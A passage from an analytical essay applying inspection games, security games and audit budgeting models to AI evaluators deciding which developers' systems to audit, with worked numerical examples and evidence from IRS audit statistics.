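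An evaluator can announce the probability of an inspection without announcing its date. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* starts from the intuition that surprise is particularly useful when the inspectee can take steps to avoid detection. A developer that knew the week of the inspection could prepare for it, which would lower d.

### Disclosed audits of data deletion

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares disclosed and undisclosed auditing in a more detailed model. Laws in the EU and China require companies to delete people's personal data on request, but an AI model trained on the data still carries its influence. Machine unlearning, which removes that influence without retraining the model from scratch, tends to make the model less accurate, so companies have a reason to do it badly. In the game, the company chooses how thoroughly to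 unlearn and the auditor chooses how many tests to run, at a fixed cost per test. Each test is more likely to expose a company that has unlearned less thoroughly. A company that fails any test pays a fine and has to bring its unlearning up to a minimum standard.

Lin and colleagues prove that the auditor always does better by announcing the number of tests in advance, but compliance doesn't always improve. The auditor cares about both how thoroughly the company deletes data and how much money it makes from fines after paying for tests. If it cares enough about money, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the company deletes less. This can't happen in the two-by-two game, where the developer complies either fully or not at all.

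This drawback depends on the auditor valuing the fines. Secret tests can't influence a company that doesn't know about them, so in this model the only reason to run them is to collect fines. An auditor that kept no fines would run no secret tests, so disclosure could only increase testing.

In simulations, disclosed auditing raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% and the company's by up to 75%, compared with an auditor that ignores how the company will react. That is a weak baseline, and Lin and colleagues calibrated the simulations on a digit-recognition model with only 7,850 parameters, so the proof is better evidence for disclosure than these percentages are.

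### Mistakes, unknown odds and missing penalties

The game treats a violation as a choice, but many failures of AI systems are mistakes. If a developer believes that its model is safe, the threat of an audit may not change what it does, and the evaluator faces a fixed failure rate. In that case, q* is the break-even failure rate, and an audit is worth its price only if the actual rate is above 1.25% for the small system or 8% for the large one.

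Suppose both systems fail by accident 3% of the time. Auditing the small one averts $12,000 of harm on average and costs $5,000. Auditing the large one averts $75,000 on average and costs $200,000. The evaluator will audit the small system and not the large one, as we would expect from the neglect argument. So the argument is much more convincing for accidents than for deliberate violations. Carelessness falls between the two because a developer can choose how much to spend on avoiding mistakes.

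Some developers may also comply whatever the odds, perhaps because of strict internal rules. In Lukyanov's version of the basic game, this doesn't lower the overall violation rate. If half of all developers like the large one always complied, the others would violate 16% of the time, and the overall rate would still be 8%.

A developer also needs to estimate p, and may have to guess from experience. In Lukyanov's main model, the firm doesn't know whether the inspector can audit regularly or has so little capacity that it rarely can. Each period without an audit makes the firm more confident that the inspector lacks capacity. After enough such periods, the firm violates, even if the inspector is capable and trying as hard as it can. In one of Lukyanov's examples, the deterrence threshold is about 20%, and a single missed audit lowers the firm's estimate of the audit probability from 20% to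 13%. The chance of an undetected violation in the next period is then 83%, compared with 12% after an audit that found nothing. Lukyanov chose these numbers as an illustration, and a single missed audit would usually matter less. But the example suggests that a new evaluator can gain from an early audit even if it finds no problems, because it proves that the evaluator can carry one out.

When audits are voluntary, the penalty F may be zero. In that case, no audit probability can deter a developer that gains from violating, and audits are useful only for what they find. Bad publicity, lost customers or lawsuits can replace a fine, but outsiders would struggle to estimate their size.

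Legal penalties can be weak too. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that only 1.3% of investigations by EU data-protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to fines. Some of those investigations presumably found nothing wrong, but a developer will still discount F by the chance of escaping punishment after detection. If only one detected violation in ten led to the full penalty, F would effectively fall to $100,000 for the small system and $500,000 for the large one. Violating would then be profitable in both cases, even if the evaluator audited every time. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028, so p will be certain for them. Whether those audits deter violations will depend on how often auditors detect violations and what happens to the developer afterwards.

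## Dividing one budget among systems with different audit costs

In the worked example of the inspection game, the evaluator could afford to audit both systems. An evaluator with less money has to choose, and the neglect argument's second premise is that it will choose the systems that are cheaper to audit. Whether that is the right choice depends on how much harm the evaluator can prevent with each dollar. The best plan sometimes leaves the costly system unaudited, but fairly small changes in the assumptions can reverse this.

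### Harm averted per dollar

Suppose the evaluator can announce its audit probabilities and developers believe it. A developer complies once the audit probability reaches the deterrence threshold, b/(dF). (In practice the evaluator would go slightly above the threshold, but the extra cost is trivial.) Each audit costs c, so deterring one system costs an average of

c·b/(dF)

a year. The evaluator then averts the whole harm H, so the harm averted per dollar is

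H·d·F/(b·c).

A system ranks high on this measure if a violation would be very harmful, if audits are cheap and reliable, or if the penalty is many times the developer's gain.

For each small system in the example, the threshold is 12.5% and an audit costs $5,000, so deterrence costs $625 a year. It averts $500,000 of harm, or $800 for each dollar spent. For the large system, the threshold is 40% and an audit costs $200,000, so deterrence costs $80,000 a year. It averts $5 million of harm, or $62.50 for each dollar spent. Spending on a small system therefore averts almost 13 times as much harm per dollar, even though a violation there does only a tenth as much harm as one at the large system.

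Suppose the evaluator now has 100 small systems, each with its own developer, and one large system. Deterring them all would cost $142,500 a year, but the evaluator has an average of only $100,000. It could deter all the small systems for $62,500 and avert $50 million of harm, but the remaining $37,500 is less than half of what it needs to deter the large one. Or it could deter the large system for $80,000 and 32 small ones with the other $20,000, averting $16 million of harm plus the large system's H.

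The table compares these plans for different values of H, counting only the harm that deterrence averts.

| Harm from a violation at the large system (H) | Harm averted per dollar at the large system | Total if the evaluator deters all 100 small systems | Total if it deters the large system and 32 small ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $62.50 | $50 million | $21 million |
| $34 million | $425 | $50 million | $50 million |
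| $50 million | $625 | $50 million | $66 million |
| $64 million | $800 | $50 million | $80 million |

At the original $5 million, the evaluator does better by not deterring the large system. Spending another $42,500 a year would avert that $5 million too, which is a reason to increase the budget but not to divide it differently.

Deterring the large system becomes the better plan once H exceeds $34 million, but the per-dollar ranking doesn't put it first until H exceeds $64 million. The ranking undervalues the large system because it counts the full $80,000 as a cost, even though $37,500 of that would otherwise deter nobody. The evaluator has to take only the other $42,500 from the small systems, where it would have deterred 68 of them and averted $34 million in harm.

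This is a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to fill a bag with the most valuable things it can carry. Choosing things in order of value per kilogram works for flour, because you can use up the remaining capacity with part of a sack. It can fail for objects that can't be divided, because they may leave capacity that no other object fits. Deterrence in this game can't be divided either, since auditing the large system at half the threshold doesn't deter its developer by half.

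The leftover $37,500 would pay for auditing the large system with a probability of about 19%, which wouldn't deter the developer but would catch a violation about 9% of the time. If we count this too, H has to exceed about $37.5 million before the evaluator should switch plans.

Because deterrence is all or nothing here, spreading audits evenly can waste them. With $31,250, the evaluator could audit every small system with a probability of 6.25% and deter none of their developers. It could instead audit 50 of the systems with a probability of 12.5% each and deter the developers of all 50. Lando and Shavell (2004), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, show that such concentration can be worthwhile even when violations are equally common everywhere. For example, a tax authority might do well to audit one region more heavily than another where people cheat just as often. An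 evaluator may therefore be using its money well when it ignores half its systems, even if that half is no safer than the rest.

### A hard limit on yearly spending

So far the $100,000 has been an annual average, so the evaluator can spend $200,000 on the large system in two years out of five, as long as it spends less in the others. Models of this kind often make the same assumption. In *Allocating Limited Resources to Protect a Massive Number of Targets* (2019), targets differ in how much they cost to protect, and the budget limits only the defender's expected cost, which is the sum of each target's cost multiplied by the probability of protecting it.

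An evaluator that lives on a yearly grant may not have this freedom. If it can never spend more than $100,000 in a year, it can never pay for a $200,000 audit. The large system then has no chance of being audited, even if a violation would do a billion dollars of harm. A developer that knows the evaluator's budget and the price of an audit can work this out.

The limit makes almost no difference to the small systems. The evaluator can draw 13 of the 100 names each year, which gives every small developer a 13% chance of an audit and costs $65,000. A larger evaluator with a limit of $1 million and ten large systems to watch could similarly draw four of them to audit each year, for $800,000. A yearly limit is therefore much more likely to cause neglect when many small evaluators each have their own budget.

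A shallower audit might fit under the limit. Suppose the evaluator could examine the large system for $100,000, with a 25% chance of detecting a violation instead of 50%. The deterrence threshold would double to 80%, so the average cost would still be $80,000. But if the detection probability fell below 20%, the developer would gain from violating even if an audit were certain. The evaluator could also split an audit into two stages and pay for the expensive one only when the cheap one gives it a reason to.

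### The case for easy targets

Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2006), in *Optimal enforcement policy and firms’ emissions and compliance with environmental taxes*, give the neglect of difficult targets its clearest theoretical defence. In their model, firms pay a tax t on each unit of pollution, but they report their own emissions and can lie. A firm that emits e and reports z pays tz. The agency audits it with probability p, and an audit proves the true level with probability d. If that happens, the firm pays the tax it evaded and a penalty θ, which rises more and more steeply with the amount it concealed. The firm's expected profit is

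λg(e) − tz − pd[t(e − z) + θ(e − z)],

where g(e) is the benefit of polluting, such as lower production costs, and λ is larger for firms that gain more from it.

Audits affect the firm only through pd, the chance that it is audited and the audit succeeds. When pd is zero, the firm pollutes as much as it likes and reports nothing. As pd rises, the firm cuts its emissions but still reports nothing. It starts to report more honestly only after its emissions have fallen to the level it would choose under perfect monitoring.

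The agency can afford a fixed number of audits, which all cost the same, and wants to minimize total emissions. It knows d for every firm and announces its audit probabilities in advance. Firms differ in d because, for example, some pollutants stay in the environment longer or are easier to trace to a particular factory.

Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo prove that the agency should start with the firms whose emissions are easiest to prove, unless it has enough money to bring every firm's emissions as low as audits can. The proof assumes that each increase in the audit probability reduces a firm's emissions by less than the one before. If the budget allows, the easiest firms receive just enough audits to keep their emissions at the perfect-monitoring level. Firms that are harder to catch receive some audits but pollute more, and firms with d below a cut-off receive none. A bigger budget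 lowers the cut-off but doesn't remove it until the agency can afford all the audits it wants.

Under this policy, the agency never inspects the firms that pollute most, and they pollute most because it doesn't inspect them. Without audits, every firm in this version of the model would pollute equally. If AI developers respond in the same way, a survey would find that unaudited developers comply less than others, consistent with the risk premise, even if they were no worse to begin with.

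Under this policy, every firm also reports zero emissions and evades the tax, including those the agency has deterred from polluting. Getting firms to report honestly would use up audits without reducing pollution. Someone who judged the agency by the accuracy of these reports would think it had failed completely.

In a second version of the model, firms are equally easy to catch but differ in λ. The agency then concentrates on the firms that gain least from polluting, because they are the most willing to stop, and ignores those that gain most. The ratio F/b has the same effect in the deterrence rule, which is partly why the large system ranks low.

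These results depend on the evaluator committing to an audit policy in advance. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo contrast their model with one by the economist Nicola Persico, in which the police can't commit and devote more effort to the group with more to gain from crime. In the worked example, an evaluator without commitment would get much less for its money. It would spend the same $62,500 on the small systems and the rest on the large one, whose developer would always violate. But the small systems' developers would also violate about 16% of the time, because if they violated less often, the evaluator would find more by moving its audits to the large system. Those extra violations would do about $7 million of harm a year.

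### When harm rises with audit cost

Every audit costs the same in the pollution model, but the model still applies to systems whose audits differ in price. Since firms respond only to pd, an audit that is half as likely to succeed is much like one that costs twice as much. By this reasoning, an AI evaluator should start with the systems that have the lowest c/d. This ratio is $6,250 for a small system in the example and $400,000 for the large one.

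The argument does not carry over from pollution to AI because of a different assumption. The agency wants to reduce total emissions, so a tonne counts the same whether the firm that emits it is easy or hard to catch. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo acknowledge that strong local effects would complicate the agency's aims. Suppose a tonne from a factory next to a school did three times as much damage as a tonne from another factory, but the agency was half as likely to prove that the factory near the school had emitted it. The first audit of that factory would then avert one and a half times as much damage as the first audit of the other, so the agency should start with the harder target.

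The deterrence rule puts a costly system first only if the harm from a violation grows by a larger factor than the cost of deterring it. The large system costs 40 times as much to audit as a small one, so if everything else were equal, a violation would have to do more than 40 times as much harm for the large system to rank higher. But audits of the large system are also less reliable, and its penalty is weaker relative to its developer's gain. These differences raise the required ratio to 128, so if a violation by a small system does $500,000 of harm, one by the large system must do more than $64 million.

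Harm plausibly does grow that fast with audit cost for faults that affect every user, since one system can have thousands of times as many users as another and its audit won't cost thousands of times as much. But harm need not grow with audit cost when the cost comes from a system being closed. A small internal tool may be very hard for outsiders to examine, but that doesn't make it dangerous.

A developer's gain from violating may also grow with scale. If the large developer stood to gain $2 million instead of $1 million, the evaluator would have to audit it with a probability of 80%, at an average cost of $160,000. This exceeds the whole budget, so the evaluator couldn't afford to deter the developer however great the harm. If the gain exceeded $2.5 million, even a guaranteed audit wouldn't deter the developer unless the penalty also rose.

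The evaluator also has to guess H before examining the system. In the example, guessing $5 million when H is really $50 million would lead the evaluator to choose the wrong plan. Such an error is easy to imagine for a new and very capable model. By comparison, the evaluator will usually have a good idea of what an audit costs.

### Violators who look for the weakest point

All these calculations assume that deterring one developer has no effect on the others. The results change if a violator can move to whichever system has the least protection.

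Suppose one company owned all 101 systems in the example and could commit a violation at only one of them. With no audits, it would choose the large system, where it gains most. Deterring violations at all 100 small systems would therefore achieve nothing. If the evaluator deterred a violation at the large system instead, the company would choose an unaudited small one, and the harm would fall from $5 million to $500,000. An audit probability of 36%, below the 40% threshold, would be enough and would cost $72,000. The company's average gain from a violation at the large system would then be $100,000, the same as at an unaudited small one.

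Game theorists study this situation with security games. A defender with limited resources announces how likely it is to protect each target, and an attacker observes this and strikes where it expects to gain most. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such models to plan patrols, and that this has saved the US government more than $100 million.

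Kim and colleagues propose using security games to plan AI evaluations. The targets would be areas of use, such as coding, medicine and law, and the resources would be reviewers, both human experts and weaker language models. Coding mistakes may be common but fairly harmless, while medical ones may be rarer and much more serious. The evaluator would work out how much effort each area should get, and the reviewers would then try to make the model misbehave there. The attacker could be someone who exploits lightly monitored areas, or could represent uncertainty about where the model will fail.

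Kim and colleagues report no experiments on their proposal, and they list several unsolved problems. Evaluators would have to quantify the harm from rare, severe failures, compare reviewers who make different kinds of mistakes, and infer how attackers behave from limited records of past attempts. Airports face some of the same difficulties. But an airport has a fixed list of terminals and checkpoints, while many language model tasks combine several skills and don't divide neatly into targets.

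Whether the attacker is realistic depends on the harm. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can try several models and use the one with the weakest safeguards. Similarly, a developer may choose which of its own models to test less carefully. Companies that decide separately whether to obey the rules are more like the polluting firms, because deterring one doesn't give another a new reason to violate them. Nobody chooses where accidents happen, so an evaluator that planned only for a clever attacker might spend too much on unlikely failures.

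The same problem can arise within a single audit. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026), an auditor measures several kinds of harm but has limited capacity to follow them up. It must also add random noise to its statistics to protect people's privacy, so it gets better evidence about some harms than others. Because the developer responds to this unevenness, the paper's main aim for audit design is to reduce the gaps in what the auditor can observe, weighted by their importance for welfare.

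### Limits that money cannot remove

An inspector may also face a limit on how closely it can examine each target. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) models an inspector with one budget and a violator that owns several sites. In its numerical example, violating is worth 30, 25, 20, 18, 12, 10 and 7 units at the seven sites, and each unit of inspection at a site reduces that value by one. The inspector's first five units all go to the site with the highest value, until its value falls to 25. The next ten go to the top two sites, until both fall to 20, and so on. Reducing the value to zero at every site takes 122 units.

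Deutsch and colleagues then limit the inspector to 8 units at the fourth site, so violating there is always worth at least 10 to the owner. The inspector can usefully spend 55 units to reduce the value of violating at the more tempting sites to 10 as well. Spending more has no further effect, and the owner still violates. An AI developer that lets outsiders examine one of its models only superficially creates a similar limit.

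A larger budget can even make the inspector's results look worse. With just under 5 units, the inspector concentrates on the top site, and inspections recover about 50 units of value. With slightly more, it has to watch two sites. The owner then violates a third of the time at the second site, which is barely inspected, and inspections recover only about 33 units. The inspector needs a budget of 7.5 units to recover 50 again. This measure leaves out the damage that violations do in the absence of inspections, so a lower figure doesn't necessarily mean more harm. But an evaluator whose funders judge it by what its audits find would have a reason to limit the number of targets.

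Some evaluators can't examine certain systems at all. Audit games, which are closely related to security games, can take this into account. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models an auditor such as a hospital that checks whether employees are looking at patients' records without good reason. The auditor chooses both a penalty and audit probabilities, and harsher penalties harm it by creating a fearful workplace. In this first model, the auditor can audit only one target at a time.

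*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to several inspectors, each of whom can examine one target and may lack the expertise or authority to examine some targets. If only certain inspectors can examine a group of targets, the audit probabilities for that group can't add up to more than the number of those inspectors. For example, suppose ten organisations can each carry out one audit a year, but only two have agreements that let them examine large closed models in depth. If there are five such models, the two organisations can audit them with an average probability of 40%, which is exactly the deterrence threshold for the large system in the worked example. With a sixth model, they can deter only five of the six developers.

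Funding an eleventh organisation without such an agreement would produce one more audit of an open model and none of a closed one. The records would then seem to show a growing preference for systems that are easy to audit, even though every organisation would be examining the most important system it could audit.

### What a fixed budget does to the number of violators

When the number of audits is fixed, developers also affect each other even if they have no dealings with each other. The more of them violate the rules, the less likely any particular one is to be audited.

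Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, analyse this problem for people who may exaggerate their claims to benefits or credit. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit. The highest payment is $1,000, the next highest is $900, and anyone whom an audit catches lying pays a $2,000 penalty. If everyone claims the highest payment and the agency can afford 50 audits, each applicant has a 5% chance of an audit. Someone entitled to $900 gains $100 by lying and loses an average of $100 in penalties, so that person does no better by being honest. The paper's formula shows that universal lying can persist with 50 audits or fewer, whatever the agency's policy. The agency can then do no better than spend its whole budget auditing people who claim the highest payment. With more than 50 audits, it can design a policy that prevents universal lying.

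AI developers could create the same problem if a law let them classify their own systems by risk and required less of systems in the lowest category. Almost every developer might then choose that category, and an evaluator with too few audits couldn't single any of them out as unusual.

Governments can give an enforcement agency a fixed target instead of a fixed budget. In *Enforcement missions*, Heyes and Kapur (2009) compare these approaches for environmental agencies and find that, in plausible settings, an agency with a fixed target and a flexible budget achieves the same result at lower cost. A likely explanation is that under a fixed budget, one firm's violations draw inspectors away from other firms, which encourages those firms to violate too. Under a fixed target, the agency has to respond to more violations with more inspections, which gives firms a reason to comply.

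It would be hard to give an AI evaluator such a target. An environmental agency can measure the pollution in a river whether or not it has inspected the factories upstream. An AI evaluator may know about dangerous behaviour mainly from its own audits, so it could appear to meet its target by looking less carefully.

Heyes and Kapur also find that inspecting a fixed fraction of firms is never optimal in their model. A rule that evaluators must audit a tenth of all AI systems each year would be easy to announce and check, which would help with commitment. But if evaluators could choose which tenth, they could meet the requirement by auditing only systems that are cheap to audit.

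Automated monitoring might not reduce harm, even if it lets a regulator watch many systems at once for little money. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a firm that, once caught and punished, can pay to redesign its conduct, producing a modified violation that the regulator has to detect again. If the regulator invests enough in monitoring, the firm stops after the first detection. Below that threshold, better monitoring may only give the regulator more violations to deal with, while the firm keeps redesigning and total harm stays the same. The threshold rises if the firm can use AI to make redesign cheaper.

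Jin and colleagues add that when people have to review what the AI flags, false alarms matter as much as the ability to detect violations. Suppose a monitoring tool watches 1,000 systems, ten of which violate the rules. It flags 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The regulator then has about 59 flagged systems, nine of them violators. If its staff can review only 20, they will find about three violators. Even if the tool flagged every violator, the staff would still find only three or four. If the false alarm rate fell to 1% instead, the tool would flag about 19 systems, and the staff could review them all and find nine violators.

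## How tax authorities choose whom to audit, and what the audits yield

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is a good test of whether inspectors on a fixed budget favour targets that are cheap to inspect. Congress sets its budget, it can audit only a small fraction of the returns it receives, and its most demanding audits take at least fifty times as many hours as its simplest ones. Outsiders can see from public data whom it audits and how much money the audits bring in.

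### How the IRS selects returns

The IRS first uses computers to compare tax returns with what employers and other third parties report paying people. If the figures don't match, it contacts the taxpayer, but it doesn't count this as an audit. The IRS closed 987,460 of these cases in fiscal year 2025, about twice the number of audits, according to *Compliance presence*, a chapter of its annual statistics. The check costs little but works only for income that someone else reports. *IRS Audits Poorest Families at Five Times the Rate for Everyone Else*, by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, quotes a Treasury estimate that people pay about 99% of the tax due on wages but only 45% of that due on less visible income.

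The IRS chooses returns to audit using risk scores, third-party information and tips from whistleblowers. It keeps the details secret, but *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) outlines the process for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). This credit tops up the earnings of low-paid workers, mainly those with children, and the IRS pays it even to people who owe no tax. The IRS compares claims for children with other records and the person's past returns. It gives a risk score to claims that show signs of a problem, and the score helps it decide which ones to audit. About 78% of returns with the credit never get a score.

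Even so, the scoring flags far more returns than the IRS can examine. The IRS flagged about 6.4 million returns in fiscal year 2017, according to its 2019 explanation of its audit policy. It closed about 327,000 audits of credit claims that year, roughly one for every twenty flagged returns.

Partnerships need a different method. A partnership is a business with two or more owners that usually pays no income tax itself but passes its profits and losses to the partners, who report them on their own returns. *Tax Enforcement* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes how partnership returns are selected. A statistical model compares items on each return across groups of partnerships and over several years, then rates the return as low, medium or high risk. Staff read some of the high-risk returns and recommend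 which to audit.

### A letter or a visit

The IRS audits most claims for the credit by post. It holds back the refund and gives the claimant 30 days to send documents, such as a birth certificate to prove a family relationship or school records to show where a child lives. If the claimant doesn't reply, it writes again, and after about six months without an answer it refuses the whole credit. The tax examiners who handle these cases don't need accounting skills. The IRS says that a postal audit of a credit claim takes about five hours, and that postal audits cost about $150 each. GAO's *Tax Compliance* (2022) puts the average audit of a credit claimant at 1.6 hours in 2021, perhaps because that figure leaves out administrative support.

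The IRS reports averages of 61 to 251 hours per audit for people with incomes of $10 million or more. A revenue agent, the most highly trained kind of examiner, goes through the records at the taxpayer's place of business and may need help from an engineer, an economist or an appraiser. The IRS says agents need at least two to three years of training and experience before they can audit a complex return.

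Audits of large partnerships, which GAO defines as those with at least $100 million in assets and 100 partners, take longer still. Examiners spent an average of 345 hours on each one, spread over 614 days. Partnerships can own parts of other partnerships, and by 2019 nearly a third of large partnerships had 20 or more layers of this ownership. The auditor has to trace income through every layer to find out who owes the tax, and in some structures the income loops back to the partnership it came from.

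### Fewer agents and fewer audits of high incomes

In 2019, Senator Ron Wyden asked the IRS commissioner, Charles Rettig, why the agency audited people who claimed the credit more often than most other taxpayers. According to a summary by the former IRS economist Kim Bloomquist, Rettig blamed a decade of budget cuts, which had made it hard to hire and keep the experienced examiners who audit wealthy people. He said that lower-graded staff lacked the skills to take over this work and that audit policy would not change much without more money.

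Staffing records support this. TRAC counted 41% fewer revenue agents in 2021 than in 2010, but 1% more tax examiners. The table shows GAO's figures for the change in audit rates. The rates for 2019 are slightly too low because the IRS could still open audits of that year's returns when GAO collected the data in January 2022.

| Income on the return | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | Change from 2010 to 2019 |
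|---|---|---|---|---|
| People claiming the credit, at any income | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.8% | −58% |
| Under $25,000 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.4% | −61% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% | −81% |
| $200,000 to $500,000 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.2% | −92% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 8.2% | 2.4% | 1.0% | −87% |
| $10 million or more | 21.2% | 8.7% | 3.9% | −81% |

Audit rates fell for everyone, and by more than 80% in every income group above $100,000. The richest people still faced the highest audit rate in 2019. The IRS seems to have neglected the well-off more than the richest, since it audited people with incomes of $200,000 to $500,000 less than a quarter as often as people who claimed the credit.

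The cuts also made complex audits take more staff time. When an agent left, a colleague took over the case and had to review the work so far. Partly for this reason, the average audit of someone with an income above $200,000 took more than twice as many hours in 2021 as in 2010. Audits of people with lower incomes took about as long as before. In the models in earlier sections, the audit cost c is a fixed property of the target, but at the IRS it also depended on the budget.

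Rettig's argument about skills resembles the audit game in which only some inspectors can examine certain targets. The IRS could not turn a tax examiner into a revenue agent in the short run. But over several years it could choose whom to hire, and TRAC reports that it tended to hire tax examiners, who are cheaper, instead of replacing agents. The number of tax examiners rose from about 10,200 to 12,400 in fiscal year 2020 alone. An AI evaluator that hires only people who can run standard benchmarks would similarly lack staff for evaluations that require other skills.

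Audits have also become less thorough, which audit rates don't show. In fiscal year 2020, revenue agents carried out 63% of the audits of people with incomes above $1 million. According to TRAC, that share had fallen to 46% two years later. The other audits could be as limited as a letter about one deduction.

Audit counts can also overstate the effort spent on short audits. In fiscal year 2021, people with incomes below $25,000 who claimed the credit accounted for 47% of all audits of individuals. But if these audits took 1.6 hours each, compared with 6.5 hours for the average audit, they used only about 11% of auditors' time. Stopping them all would then have freed only that share of time for complex cases, even if the same auditors could have handled both.

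### Large partnerships

GAO found that the IRS audited 54 of 20,052 large partnerships (0.3%) for 2019, down from 109 of 7,865 (1.4%) for 2007. IRS officials blamed the decline on the budget, but the audits had also found little. Almost 81% of the audits for 2010 to 2018 led to no change in the return, more than double the rate for large corporations. When auditors did make changes, they reduced the partnership's income by $264,000 on average. The comparable audits of large corporations added an average of $4.5 million in tax.

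Large partnerships may have followed the rules, but some auditors probably ran out of time. The IRS normally has three years to assess more tax, and the average audit ended 1,090 days after the partnership filed its return, five days before that limit.

The selection model may also have picked the wrong partnerships. The IRS had tested it on returns it already considered risky, so the tests couldn't reveal problems in other returns. The IRS had also never checked the model's assumptions against audit results. For example, the model looks for unusual returns, but the research that IRS officials cited to support this approach suggests that partnerships copy peers who reduce their taxes by breaking the rules. If many partnerships break the rules in the same way, their returns won't look unusual.

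With so few audits, the IRS had little evidence to improve the model. Any inspectorate can get stuck this way. If it rarely audits a group, it doesn't learn which members to audit, and its poor results then make further audits look like a waste of money.

The IRS has tried to improve its choice of audits with machine learning. *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), by TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general that oversees the IRS, reports on a programme that chose 82 very large partnerships for audit. By the end of 2025, the IRS had closed 36 of these cases, 33 of them without any change to the tax return. These results may understate what the programme will find, because 43 audits were still in progress and cases in which auditors find something often take longer. TIGTA also cites a study the IRS took part in, which estimated that audits of complex partnerships bring in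 $20 for every dollar spent. That estimate is hard to reconcile with GAO's figures, although GAO looked at changes in the partnerships' income, not at the tax their partners later paid.

In October 2023, the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets contained unexplained discrepancies. It got no reply from 163 of them and rejected the explanations of another 182. It then audited none of the 483, because it lacked staff and the three-year limit was approaching. A low-paid worker who ignores a letter about the earned income tax credit loses the credit automatically, but the IRS would have needed a full audit to act against the partnerships that ignored its letters.

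### Revenue per dollar of audit spending

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much revenue audits bring in. It uses IRS time logs and internal accounts to calculate the full cost of in-person audits, including management, buildings and technology. Wages for the hours auditors spent on cases made up only 20% of this cost.

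| Position in the income distribution | Average cost of an in-person audit | Revenue per dollar, average audit | Revenue per dollar, additional audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $5,218 | $0.96 | $1.31 |
| Top 1% | $11,382 | $4.25 | $5.82 |
| Top 0.1% | $15,170 | $6.29 | $8.62 |

Auditing someone in the top 0.1% costs almost three times as much as auditing someone in the bottom half, but brings in about nineteen times as much. The last column shows the estimated return on expanding audits. Boning and colleagues calculate that about 27% of the cost is fixed, so additional audits would cost less than the average one. To see whether additional audits would also bring in as much, they looked at the period from 2010 to 2014, when audit rates fell by 40%. If the IRS had dropped its least productive audits first, the remaining ones should have brought in more per hour. Revenue per hour stayed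 about the same, which suggests that the audits the IRS dropped were as productive as the ones it kept.

These figures leave out deterrence. To measure it, Boning and colleagues used audits that the IRS had assigned at random and followed people's tax payments for 14 years. People paid more after an audit, and the extra payments were worth 3.2 times what the audit itself raised. With this effect included, a dollar spent on additional audits brings in slightly more than $5 from the bottom half and nearly $13 from people between the 90th and 99th percentiles. If the effect were equally strong in the top 0.1%, the return there would be $36, but the sample is too small to estimate the effect precisely even for the whole top 1%.

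These estimates measure only how an audit changes the later behaviour of the person audited. They leave out the effect described by the inspection game, which is how the possibility of an audit affects people who may never have one. That effect would add to the return, but the estimates don't show whether it is larger for rich or poor taxpayers.

The main estimates cover only in-person audits, but most audits of poor people are done by post. In fiscal year 2019, the average audit of a credit claimant led to about $4,300 in additional tax. At $150 per audit, that would be $29 per dollar spent, far more than any in-person audit raised at first. However, $150 for five hours of work is $30 an hour, which looks like wages alone. If wages are a fifth of the full cost here too, a postal audit costs $750 and brings in a little under $6 per dollar spent, about the same as an in-person audit of someone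 in the top 0.1%.

Similarly, GAO found that audits of people with incomes of $5 million or more led to the most additional tax per hour, followed by audits of people who claimed the credit. The cheap audits of credit claimants were therefore among the IRS's most productive, according to its records.

### What postal audits do to claimants

Those records count the whole credit as recovered when the claimant doesn't reply, even if the claimant was entitled to it. Guyton, Leibel and colleagues found that in slightly more than half of the postal audits in their sample, nobody answered or the post office couldn't deliver the letter. The IRS refused the entire credit in more than 90% of the audits, but only 20% to 24% ended with the IRS accepting the claim or the claimant signing an agreement to give it up.

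If we count only the audits in which the claimant agreed, the return falls from nearly $6 per dollar to at most about $1.40. This count is certainly too strict, because many people who don't reply know that their claim is false. The true return lies somewhere in between, and the IRS can't narrow it down without finding out why people don't reply. Some would have struggled to get help even if they had tried, since only 11% of calls to the IRS reached a representative in 2021.

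In 2019, the news organisation ProPublica reported another result from an earlier version of the study. When the IRS audited the returns that looked most suspicious, 7% of claimants kept their credit, compared with only 10% when it audited those that looked least suspicious. We would expect a much larger difference if the audits reliably separated valid claims from invalid ones. The outcome may depend more on whether claimants can deal with the paperwork than on whether their claims are valid.

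Guyton, Leibel and colleagues also studied what happened after the audits, by comparing about 510,000 audited returns with 981,000 similar unaudited ones. The IRS doesn't choose returns at random, but chance plays a part in which of several similarly risky returns it audits, partly because the number of returns coming in varies over the filing season. The comparison leaves out the returns with the highest risk scores, because the IRS audits almost all of them.

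In the version that ProPublica described, wage earners were 68% less likely to claim the credit in the years after an audit than similar people who weren't audited, and 14% less likely to file a tax return at all. Some had presumably learned that they didn't qualify, but others may have given up money that the law entitles them to, and the data don't show who belongs to which group. The children on the audited returns often appeared on someone else's return in later years. In those cases, the government may have owed the credit to a different relative, so stopping the original claim wouldn't have saved any money.

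Boning and colleagues count higher tax payments in the years after an in-person audit as a benefit. A fall in credit claims can't be counted the same way, because government payouts also fall when an audit scares an eligible family out of claiming. AI evaluators could make a similar mistake by recording a risk averted when a small developer withdraws a harmless model because it can't afford to answer an auditor's questions.

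### Evasion that random audits miss

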